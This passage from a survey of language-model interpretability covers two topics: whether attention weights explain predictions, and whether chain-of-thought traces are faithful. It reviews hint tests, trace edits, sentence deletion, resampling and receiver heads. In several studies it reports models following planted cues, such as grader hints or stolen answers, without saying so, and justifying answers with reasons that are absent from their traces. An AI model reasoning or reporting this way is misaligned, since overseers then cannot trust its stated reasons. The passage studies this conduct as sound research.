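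A complete second model, the adversary, was trained to match the first model's predictions while attending as differently as possible. On IMDb, the adversary's attention weights reached an average distance of 0.405 from the originals, out of a maximum of 0.693, while the predictions differed by only 0.014 on average. One consistent model could therefore attend very differently from the first, but its predictions diverged more than the text-by-text search had suggested.

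The adversary's weights could then guide the simple network as well. The table gives the network's F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

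The adversary's weights were poor guides except on anaemia. The diabetes comparison is not quite fair, because the version of the adversary that supplied the weights was less accurate than the original (0.690 against 0.775). The result is more convincing on SST and IMDb, where that version was about as accurate as the original.

The guide test shows that trained attention picks out words that help to predict the label, but not that the recurrent model relied on those words. A set of weights can identify the useful words in a text without accurately describing how a particular model reached its answer.

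### An explanation or the only one

Both sides agreed that very different attention weights can give nearly the same prediction, but they disagreed about whether this matters. Jain and Wallace wanted an explanation to identify the words responsible for the output. If either "waste" or "was" can receive the attention without changing the prediction, the weights don't show which word was responsible. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers one explanation among several, and that finding another does not make the first false. If the aim is to give human readers a plausible rationale, the first rationale still does so when a second is found.

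They largely conceded the point under the stricter definition, writing that if a model can produce varied attention weights for the same prediction, analysing attention does not reveal how the model connects inputs to outputs. The weaker definition requires a plausible rationale, but only people can judge plausibility, and neither paper included human judgements.

Uniqueness is still a questionable test of a causal explanation. If a review contains both "awful" and "unwatchable", and either word is enough for a negative verdict, a model could shift all its attention from one to the other without changing its prediction. Saying that it used "awful" on a particular occasion might be correct but incomplete. The case of "was" is different because a recurrent model's summary at "was" may contain information about "waste", so the two highlights could point to the same evidence stored in two places.

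### From recurrent classifiers to generative transformers

None of these three 2019 papers tested a generative transformer, and their numerical results do not apply to one. The classifiers they tested passed everything through one attention layer just before the answer. A transformer has many heads in every layer, some of them redundant, so changing one head's weights might have little effect. Serrano and Smith also warned that a change of predicted class would be too crude a measure for language models, because almost anything might change the predicted next word.

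Some of the recurrent classifiers worked almost as well with equal attention weights, because the recurrent network had already combined information from the words. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so the model depends on attention as a whole in a way those classifiers did not.

The problem of mixed information also applies to transformers, and is probably worse there. In the 2019 experiments, mixing before a single attention layer was enough to weaken the link between attention weights and individual words, and a transformer mixes information again in every layer. Large attention weights can also have little effect in transformers, as with those on BERT's separator tokens.

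### Repairing the weights

Researchers have tried to repair attention maps by combining the weights with other quantities from the network.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) took account of the value vectors as well as the attention weights. They applied the head's output matrix to each token's value vector, multiplied the result by the attention weight and measured its length. If a sink has a weight of 0.8 and a transformed value of length 0.05, it contributes 0.04. A word with a weight of 0.2 and a transformed value of length 1 contributes 0.2, five times as much. In BERT, this measure removed most of the separator tokens' apparent importance.

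However, a vector's length does not reflect its direction. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and a long vector may point in a direction that later layers do not use. The method also describes one layer at a time, so it cannot show where the information at a position originally came from.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, follows information through several layers:

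1. Average the attention patterns of all heads in a layer.
2. Mix the result half and half with a pattern in which every token attends only to itself. This stands for the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward.
3. Multiply the mixed patterns of successive layers.

Suppose the second token of a text gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token and 0.4 to itself. After step 2, the shares are 0.3 and 0.7. Over two such layers, the first token's share becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, because some of its information arrives in the first layer and some in the second.

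Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and the equal split in step 2 is an assumption. Rollout also works badly with attention sinks. In a generative model the first token can attend only to itself, so it keeps any share it gains. With ten layers like those in the example, its share reaches 97 percent, even if its value vectors are zero and it contributes nothing.

Gradient-weighted attention scales each attention weight by how sensitive the model's output is to it. One version, Grad-SAM, computes how much the score for a chosen answer would rise if each attention weight rose slightly. It sets negative results to zero, multiplies the rest by the weights, and averages over all heads and layers. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 0.5 therefore counts for more (0.1) than a weight of 0.8 with a gradient of 0.01 (0.008).

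Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) compared such rankings on BERT classifiers in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*. They masked the words that each method ranked highest and scored the method by how far the model's confidence fell, so a higher score means a better ranking. Some methods used only the attention from BERT's classification token, the position from which it predicts the class. SHAP, which does not use attention, estimates each word's contribution by masking many combinations of words.

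| Ranking method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| The same attention, weighted by gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| Grad-SAM, using attention from all tokens | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Raw attention did better than a random order, and gradients improved it much more when the method used only attention from the classification token. When the method used attention from all tokens, most of the gain from gradients disappeared, so which attention was included mattered as much as the gradients.

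Gradient-weighted attention discards evidence against the chosen answer, and it misses influence that runs through the feed-forward networks. A gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can be near zero for a token whose removal would greatly change the output, as the sink example shows. With a generative model, someone must also decide which output token to explain, and a long answer has hundreds.

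### From a pattern to a hypothesis

The same attention plot can fit several explanations. Suppose a model is writing out its solution to a problem and, just before it gives the answer, one head attends strongly to the end of an earlier sentence that contains the number 408. The head may be copying 408 or retrieving something else that earlier layers stored at that position. It may be idle and using the full stop as an attention sink. It may also be copying 408 while another head does the same, so that its own copy makes no difference.

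Checking value norms can make the idle case less likely, and recording the head on many problems can show whether it regularly attends to intermediate results. Researchers have found heads through which many later sentences attend to a few earlier ones, which makes those earlier sentences good candidates for closer study. Kadem and Zheng likewise value attention plots as a source of hypotheses that researchers must then test by intervening. If the copying hypothesis is right, changing 408 to 418 in the trace should change the answer to match, and switching off the head should weaken this effect.

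## Testing traces with planted hints and altered steps

Researchers can test a trace by changing the question or the trace itself, running the model again and comparing the answers. These tests don't require activations or attention weights, so some of them also work on closed models.

### How a hint test works

A hint test checks whether a trace leaves out something that changed the answer. It has four steps:

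1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the same question with an added cue that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moved to C.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the cue.

The selection in step 3 matters because a trace need not mention a cue that didn't affect the answer. If 200 answers changed to C and 50 of their traces mention the professor, the model's acknowledgment rate is 25 percent.

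Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models' traces never mentioned the pattern, and when it led to a wrong answer, the traces gave detailed arguments for that answer.

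Those models wrote steps only because the prompt asked for them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models with six types of cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the cues that had changed its answers about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so about 39 percent of the time. Traces that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

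### Twelve open-weight models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and cues that always pointed to a wrong answer. Five of the cues were the professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, an answer key in the question's metadata, a note about the automated grader's expected answer, and an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission. The sixth, reordering the options to put the target answer first, changed few answers, and Young left it out of the main rates.

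The other five cues changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified 69.7 percent of the traces for those answers as relying on the cue. Rates by model ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size did not predict the rate. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3 and 81.0 percent.

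DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8 percent, almost double its rate in the earlier experiment. Young suggests that the new cues were blunter, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. In other experiments, Chua and Evans found that R1 mentioned hints 59 percent of the time, while Cornish and Rogers, who gave it logic puzzles, found that it acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. R1's acknowledgment rate therefore depends on the cues and the judge.

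Some answers may also have moved by chance, since each question ran only once with each cue. Reordering the options moved 186 of 5,976 answers to the target, about 3 percent, which gives a rough ceiling for accidental moves. If that many answers moved by chance under every cue, chance would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases for the earlier-conversation cue, but only 6 percent of the 3,232 for the stolen answer. The test counts the trace as unfaithful in these accidental cases even though there is no influence to acknowledge, which could explain part of the low acknowledgment rate for the earlier-conversation cue.

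### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Young also ran a second classifier on the same traces. It accepted any trace that contained a telltale phrase such as "professor said" and passed the rest to a panel of three judge models, which decided by majority. The table gives the acknowledgment rate, in percent, for each cue.

| Cue | Cases | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
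| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Stolen answer | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The two classifiers measure different things. Suppose a model writes in its trace that a professor favours C and then argues for C on its merits. The phrase search accepts the trace because it mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 might reject it because the written argument does not rely on the professor. Nobody labelled a sample by hand, so there is no independent standard for judging which classifier is more accurate.

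The models' relative rankings differ between the two classifiers, although Young says they are stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models with Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier and first with the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth. Small differences between published rates therefore mean little unless the rates come from the same classifier.

### The trace and the visible answer

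A chatbot's user often sees only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases where one of the same 12 models had followed the hint, and searched the trace and the answer separately for words related to it. These words appeared only in the trace in 55.4 percent of cases, in both places in 32.4 percent, only in the answer in 0.5 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent.

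The rates for traces may be too high, because the search's word lists included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up by accident in a trace of several thousand tokens. But for some models, the gap between traces and answers is too wide for accidental matches to explain. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had hint-related words in 93 percent of its traces and in none of its 819 answers.

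Young describes much of this gap as suppression, but many of the answers were a single letter. The prompt had asked the model to select exactly one option, and an answer of "C" gives no reasons, good or bad. A case from DeepSeek-R1 is more worrying because the model offered a reason that played no visible part in its decision. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, its trace contained medical grounds for one option, but the model chose the one in the hint. Its answer left out the hint and justified the choice with a claim about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the trace.

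### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

Hint tests reveal omissions, but they do not show whether the model uses the steps it does write. In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues addressed this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by altering the trace itself. Take the sum 17 × 24 + 9, with a trace that first gives 408 and then adds 9 to reach 417. Their four tests would work on it as follows:

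- In early answering, the experimenter cuts the trace short and makes the model answer at once. If the answer is 417 before the model has written 408, it did not need the written steps.
- The experimenter inserts a mistake, changing 408 to 418. An answer of 427 shows that the model used the written number. An answer of 417 shows that it ignored or corrected the mistake.
- A paraphrase keeps the meaning of each step but changes the words. If the answer changes, the original wording may have carried information that a reader would not see in it.
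- Filler replaces the steps with meaningless tokens, as in the experiments with rows of dots.

Young reports that Lanham and colleagues found the trace's influence on the answer varied substantially from task to task. Barez and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that traces become less faithful as models get larger. A plausible reason is that a larger model can solve more problems without writing out the steps, so its answer stays the same when the trace is altered. If so, a low faithfulness score reflects how easy the questions were as much as how faithful the trace was.

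A simpler version of early answering compares a model's immediate answer with its answer after reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) made this comparison for four models on 100 school mathematics problems and counted a trace as faithful if the two answers differed. With one trace per problem, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right after reasoning on 98 percent of problems, and its two answers differed on 44 percent, so reasoning clearly helped on many of them. But the comparison cannot show whether the written steps describe how it helped.

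Mehta's most striking result looks like a measurement error. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.27 with one trace per problem to 0.89 with five. Because the score is an average over individual traces, using more traces should make it more precise without changing its expected value.

Deleting a step or inserting an error may also make a model behave unpredictably simply because it would never have written the resulting text. Barez and colleagues regard separating this effect from the step's real influence as an open problem. A model may also repair a crude edit, which would hide some of the step's influence. Experiments that replace steps with text the model wrote itself suggest that crude edits do understate this influence.

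### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted sentences from the reasoning of 16 models on up to six tasks. After asking each model to think step by step, they split its response into sentences and wrote new prompts, each containing the original question and all but one of the sentences. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changed the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that led to the original answer when the prompt contained only that sentence and the question.

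Most general-purpose models had low necessity, meaning that deleting a sentence of their reasoning rarely changed the answer. For GPT-5.4, a deletion changed the answer in 0.1 percent of tests on film-review sentiment and 8.8 percent on school mathematics. For OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, the figures were 88.3 and 87.5 percent. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most frontier models write decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the written steps matter.

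The design doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the new prompt still contains the question and the model can solve it again. The model can tell that a review calling a film "very, very slow" is negative whichever sentences of the analysis are missing, so low necessity here mostly shows that the task is easy.

OpenAI hides o4-mini's reasoning trace, so the sentences deleted in the experiment must have come from the explanation in the model's visible response. The experiment therefore did not test o4-mini's trace. The model could also write a new hidden trace each time it received an edited prompt.

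Its scores are also suspicious. Sufficiency on film reviews was 1.6 percent, although the prompt contained the whole review and random guessing between the two possible answers would match the original answer about half the time. The most likely explanation is that most responses were empty or that the program reading them found no answer. The same fault would inflate necessity, because a missing answer counts as a changed one. This kind of error occurred elsewhere in the study. Claude Opus's necessity on a news classification task fell from 73 percent to 3.5 percent after Basu and Chakraborty corrected their program for reading answers.

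Missing answers may also explain why Kimi-K2.5 scored 3 percent on film reviews when it had to answer directly, and zero with stricter instructions about the format, since guessing would be right about half the time. Basu and Chakraborty instead take the scores to mean that the model cannot function without written steps.

The comparison of training methods has two weaknesses. The two DeepSeek-R1 models in the study are distilled from R1 rather than trained directly by reinforcement learning. xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4, and Basu and Chakraborty rely on the model's behaviour to classify its reasoning mode as not trained by reinforcement learning. This argument is circular, because the training method was supposed to explain the behaviour.

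They also argue that redundancy cannot explain very low necessity, because a score of 0.1 percent would require about 1,000 independent routes to the answer. However, two routes are enough. If two attention heads do the same job, for example, deleting either one alone changes nothing.

A smaller experiment with artificial reviews is more informative because it varies the task while keeping the model the same. For three of the models whose written steps were supposedly decorative, deleting a sentence from the trace changed the answer in 3 to 18 percent of tests when the review contained a single cue, and in 28 to 35 percent when it contained opposing cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Written steps seem to matter more when the model has to weigh evidence, although answers to ambiguous questions are also easier to change by any means.

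### Unfaithful traces without planted hints

Planted cues are artificial, so a model might treat them differently from ordinary influences. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning on unaltered problems. Barez and colleagues, who include Arcuschin, describe two patterns from that work.

One is silent error correction. A model might write that the hypotenuse of a triangle is 16 when it should be 13, then a few lines later add 13 to the other sides without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps literally would get the wrong perimeter. The model must have obtained 13 in a way the trace does not show, perhaps by recalculating it from the two shorter sides given in the question.

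The other pattern appeared on hard competition mathematics, including problems from the Putnam, an exam for university students. The models sometimes made a nonsensical simplification or skipped a necessary part of the argument but still gave the correct answer. They may have remembered the answer or reached it by reasoning they did not write down. A careful reader who knows the mathematics can see both patterns. But a fluent, consistent trace might hide the same kind of shortcut, so reading alone cannot establish how common these shortcuts are.

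### The case against traces as explanations

Barez and colleagues draw on these findings to argue that a trace alone is not enough to explain a model's answer. They set four requirements for a faithful trace:

- Each step is causally relevant. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the step fails this requirement.
- The conclusion depends on the written reasoning. A model that copies its answer from a hint while presenting a calculation fails this requirement.
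- The trace is complete, which means that it includes every critical cause of the answer. It need not describe every internal operation.
- The reasoning is sound by the relevant standard, such as logic or law.

Soundness fits poorly with the other three. When a model reasons badly, an accurate account of its reasoning will be unsound. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this and say soundness is not a strict requirement, but then describe all four as jointly necessary.

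They sort the evidence into three kinds of failure:

| Failure | What happens | How to detect it | What the trace is still worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-driven rationalisation | The trace argues for an answer that a cue determined | Hint tests | Misleading about how the model decided |
| Silent error correction | The model writes a wrong value and later uses the right one | Checking the steps for inconsistencies | The answer is correct, but the written route may not be |
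| Latent shortcut | The model relies partly on memory or a shortcut that the trace omits | Examining the network's internals | Incomplete but not false, and useful if other evidence supports it |

An analysis of Claude's internal computation also found evidence for the first kind. It traced Claude working backwards from a hinted answer while writing what looked like an ordinary calculation.

To find out how much research relies on traces, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers dated April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain-of-thought or a similar term. GPT-4o read excerpts from each paper and rated it on a five-level scale, from no claim about interpretability to reliance on traces for safety or deployment. It put 21.7 percent in the top two levels, where the paper's method or safety argument would fail if traces were unfaithful. Those levels included 14 of the 35 papers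 on medicine and 14 of the 37 on autonomous systems.

The overall figure is probably too high. A person classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and disagreed with GPT-4o on 10 that it had put in the top two levels. If GPT-4o flagged about 22 papers in that sample, as it did on average, nearly half were mistakes by the annotator's standard. The true share would then be nearer 12 percent, plus any papers GPT-4o missed. Most of the disputed papers used traces for something like a training reward, without claiming that the traces explain the model. A method that rewards correct steps can improve accuracy even if the steps are a poor account of the computation.

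Barez and colleagues accept that traces are useful for communication and monitoring, and they do not want developers to stop using them. They ask researchers who present a trace as an explanation to test its faithfulness and report the result. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both their paper and the earlier one by Korbak and colleagues, which recommends monitoring traces for safety.

### Omission is not misreporting

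Zaman and Srivastava replied in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Suppose a hint points to option C, so the model considers C first. It finds an argument for C, writes it down and relies on it. The trace omits why the model considered C first, but the argument in it did lead to the answer. A hint test would score this trace the same as one in which the model copied C from the hint and then invented an argument for it.

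Altering the trace can separate these cases. Breaking a key step should sometimes change the answer if the model relied on its written argument, even with the cue still in the prompt, but should have little effect if the model copied the cue. A hint test alone cannot make this distinction. Barez and colleagues also point out that a model that always mentions the hint may still write other steps that have no effect on its answer.

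The disagreement is partly about how complete an explanation has to be. Every answer depends on more details of the prompt and training than any trace could list. But a cue that changed the answer from B to C is an important cause by any ordinary standard, and someone checking for bias would want to know about it. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but still regard any notable amount of it as dangerous.

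METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that on hard tasks the trace serves as working memory, so it has to contain much of the work even if it leaves some things out. A cue that simply names option C requires no work, so the model can follow it without mentioning it. If the cue gave the answer as the result of a long calculation, the model would probably have to do that calculation in the trace, where a reader could see it. Low acknowledgment rates for simple cues therefore do not show that a model could carry out a complicated plan without revealing it.

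This argument is weaker for simple influences. A model screening job applications would not need written steps to favour a familiar surname, and its trace could discuss only qualifications. Barez and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task. They also reject the defence that people rationalise their decisions too. Courts and employers can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, but developers often present traces without any such check. They do so even though they can examine a model's internal activations in a way that nobody may examine a person's thoughts.

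## Measuring which sentences matter: resampling, receiver heads and masking

Resampling replaces a step with something else the model writes at that point, instead of deleting or corrupting the step. The experimenter then compares the outcomes of the two versions. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the sentences of 20 reasoning traces. It also measured attention between sentences in the same traces, so its results show how well text-based and attention-based measures of importance agree.

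Bogdan and colleagues used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions, and chose ten difficult problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. No sentence could make much difference on a problem that the model always solved or always failed. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, which averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. They stopped analyzing a trace once more than 98 percent of continuations gave the same answer.

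GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. The most common were active computation (33 percent), fact retrieval (20 percent), plan generation (16 percent) and uncertainty management (14 percent), which covers doubts and backtracking. Bogdan and colleagues use the term "thought anchors" for sentences with an outsized influence on the rest of the trace.

### Twenty bits or nineteen

One of the ten problems is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which would give 20 for five digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero does not count.

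In the correct trace, the model reaches an answer of 20 bits at sentence 8. Sentence 12 proposes checking this by converting the number or looking for a leading zero, and sentence 13 suggests calculating the decimal value. The model calculates this as 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so the number has 19 bits. It identifies the conflict with its earlier answer and repeats the arithmetic. Sentence 66 suggests that leading zeros are not counted.

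Resampling picks out sentence 13 as the key step. The share of continuations that ended in the right answer fell steadily between sentences 6 and 12, then rose sharply after sentence 13. A reader might well have chosen sentence 66, which contains the explanation, or sentence 12, which mentions leading zeros first. Bogdan and colleagues list five alternatives that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Two of them started to convert the number and led to the correct answer. The other three led to wrong answers, even though one of them wrote the first digit as 0110, which includes the decisive zero.

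### From 100 continuations to a score

Counterfactual importance turns this comparison into a number for each sentence:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation starts with a replacement sentence and ends in an answer.
2. Cut the trace just after the sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
3. From the continuations in step 1, keep only those whose replacement differs in meaning from the original sentence.
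4. Calculate the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers.

As a formula, this is

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

where Sᵢ is the original sentence, Tᵢ is its replacement, A′ and A are the final answers without and with the original, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from".

Step 3 is needed because a model often writes nearly the same sentence again. Suppose 80 percent of continuations are correct with the original sentence. When the model replaces that sentence 100 times, it writes a near copy 60 times, and 80 percent of those continuations are also correct. The other 40 times it writes something different, and 40 percent are correct. Across all 100 replacements, 64 percent are correct and the KL divergence is about 0.07. Using only the 40 different sentences, the divergence is about 0.38, which better reflects what the original sentence contributed.

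Bogdan and colleagues compared meanings using a small model that turns each sentence into a vector. They counted two sentences as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors was below 0.8, the median for originals and their replacements. This filter may work poorly for calculations. The small model could easily rate "6 × 65536 = 393216" and the same line with one wrong digit as nearly identical, and the filter would then discard the replacements in which the reasoning model miscalculated. In that case, the score for a calculation would measure the effect of doing something else at that point, but not the effect of miscalculating.

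Scores are also unreliable when few replacements pass the filter. Bogdan and colleagues give fewer than ten as an example, and resampling a calculation produces a different sentence less often than resampling a plan does. The model may also write the missing sentence a few lines later, a problem that *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses. The method also takes a lot of compute. An average trace needs about 14,400 continuations, even though those sampled after one sentence can be reused as the ones before the next.

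### Why forced answers favour calculations

Forced answering is a way to score sentences with less compute. It repeats the early-answering test after every sentence. Bogdan and colleagues sampled 100 answers at each point, and a sentence scored highly if the answers before and after it differed. Active computation sentences scored highest on this measure. On counterfactual importance, plan generation and uncertainty management scored above active computation and fact retrieval, as they did in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

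Forced answering measures what the model can answer from the text so far. The plan in sentence 13 supplies no new digits, so a model forced to answer at that point is unlikely to change its answer from 20. Its forced answer can change only as the conversion produces results. Resampling lets the model carry out the plan, so the plan's score includes the effect of the steps that follow from it. Once the plan is written, the model would usually do the same arithmetic anyway, so each line of that arithmetic adds little to the score.

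A calculation can therefore be necessary for an answer and still have low counterfactual importance. Forced answering is better than resampling at locating where the model worked out the answer. Resampling is better at locating where the answer could still have changed, which is the information a developer needs to find where a wrong answer became likely.

The low ranking of calculations may not hold for every model. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step changed the probability that the model would reach its original final answer. They used 50 continuations per step and did not filter out replacements similar to the original step. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95 percent confident that it moved the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Such steps were fairly rare. In correct responses from the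 small model Qwen3-1.7B in its thinking mode, uncertainty management and active computation were most often consequential. This agrees with Bogdan and colleagues about doubts and backtracking, but not about calculations. The missing filter could explain the difference, because without it a correct sum is also compared with wrong attempts at the same sum, which makes it look more consequential. The difference could also arise because the model was much smaller, or because the steps were blocks of text between blank lines instead of sentences.

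### Effects on later sentences

The same continuations can show how one sentence affects another. Bogdan and colleagues counted how often a sentence similar to a given later one appeared when the earlier sentence was kept, then subtracted how often it appeared when the earlier sentence was replaced with a different one. A score of 0.39 means the earlier sentence raised the probability of the later one by 39 percentage points.

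In one incorrect trace, the model tried to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number 488 pages. A planning sentence about counting the 4s in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. Much later, the model calculated 187 − 98 = 89 and wrote that this seemed "quite a large difference". That remark raised the probability of each of five later checking sentences by 0.25 to 0.32.

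The checks did not correct the answer. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place when there are 49, and the correct difference is 90. A sentence can strongly affect what a model writes next without making the answer more likely to be right, so its scores for influence on later text and on the answer can differ.

### How to find a receiver head

If later sentences depend on an anchor, some attention heads might attend to it repeatedly. To look for such heads, Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's token-to-token attention weights within every pair of sentences, producing a sentence-by-sentence matrix. For each sentence, they then averaged the attention it received from later sentences at least four places away. If a head concentrates on a few sentences, these averages spike at those sentences.

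Kurtosis measures how much extreme values dominate a set of numbers. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. With 100 sentences, the kurtosis is about 98 if one receives all the attention and about 8 if ten share it equally. Bogdan and colleagues calculated the kurtosis for every head in every trace, averaged it over the traces, and called the heads with the highest values receiver heads.

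Heads that scored highly on one half of the problems tended to score highly on the other half (r = 0.67), so receiver heads are reasonably stable, at least across problems of one kind. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Much of the agreement is therefore not specific to receiver heads and may come from things that affect most heads, such as a sentence's position.

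Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and very little to calculations. But a sentence's score also depends on its position. A late sentence shares attention with more earlier sentences, which lowers its score, but is closer to the sentences that attend to it, which raises it. Bogdan and colleagues left out the nearest sentences and found no sign that position had invalidated their results, but made no further correction. Since some types of sentence occur mainly early or late in a trace, position could account for part of the difference between types.

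They also tested whether training for reasoning strengthens this concentration. In the reasoning version of Qwen-14B, the sentences that attracted the most attention from receiver heads received about 1.8 times as much as such sentences did in the base version, which read the same traces. Llama-8B showed no such difference, so the effect may be specific to Qwen-14B.

### Switching off receiver heads

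To test whether the model needs these heads, Bogdan and colleagues ablated large groups of them on 32 MATH problems, running the model 16 times on each. For comparison, they ablated equal numbers of other heads in the same layers. With all 1,920 heads in place, accuracy was 64.1 percent.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
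| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Ablating 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Ablating 512 heads produced a significant gap between the two groups (p = 0.02), which remained when runs that never reached an answer were excluded.

This modestly supports the idea that receiver heads matter more than others. The 512 heads make up over a quarter of the model's attention heads and were the majority in some late layers, so the comparison group had to include some of the same heads. Sentence scores in the main analysis came from only the top 16, and removing 128 had no clear effect on accuracy. The experiment also doesn't show why accuracy fell when all 512 were removed, since these heads may have other functions.

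### Hiding one sentence from the rest

The third method, attention masking, tests individual links between sentences. The experimenter keeps the trace unchanged but stops all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every head and layer. The model then processes the rest of the trace again. For each later token, the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the mask measures how much the masked sentence mattered. Averaging the logarithms of these divergences over the tokens in a later sentence gives the strength of the link between the two sentences.

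Masking measures a sentence's direct effects. If the model wrote 419,430 in sentence 32 and repeated it in sentence 33, masking sentence 32 might change little, because the model can still read the number in sentence 33. Resampling measures the total effect, including everything the model would have written differently afterward. The drawback of masking is that it creates an artificial situation, in which later sentences refer to something the model cannot access.

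In the base-16 trace, masking showed a link from the doubt in sentence 12 to the 19-bit result in sentence 43, and from there to sentence 65, a question about why the two answers differ. It also showed a link from sentence 12 to the explanation in sentence 66. Bogdan and colleagues interpret these links as a self-correction pattern in which two conclusions conflict and the model resolves the conflict. The link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 could also come from repeated wording. Sentence 12 contains the words "leading zero", so hiding it could make "leading zeros" in sentence 66 less predictable even if the model were only repeating a phrase.

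*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative called AttriCoT. It removes sentences from the text and records how the log probability of every later sentence changes. It then fits a linear model that gives each earlier sentence a weight. In the basic version, which removes one sentence at a time, the weight is the drop in log probability when that sentence is missing.

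Wei and colleagues compared the methods by removing highly ranked sentences and measuring the effect on the model's output. On school mathematics, AttriCoT scored up to 15 to 30 percent better than masking, depending on the model. A test based on removing text probably favors a method that also works by removing text. They also point out that their method explains one particular trace, while resampling describes the range of traces the model could have written. A sentence can therefore be important in one sense but not the other.

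### How well the methods agree

Bogdan and colleagues compared the three methods using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They ranked single sentences by their effect on later text for the comparisons with receiver heads, and ranked pairs of sentences for the others.

| Methods compared | Average ρ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
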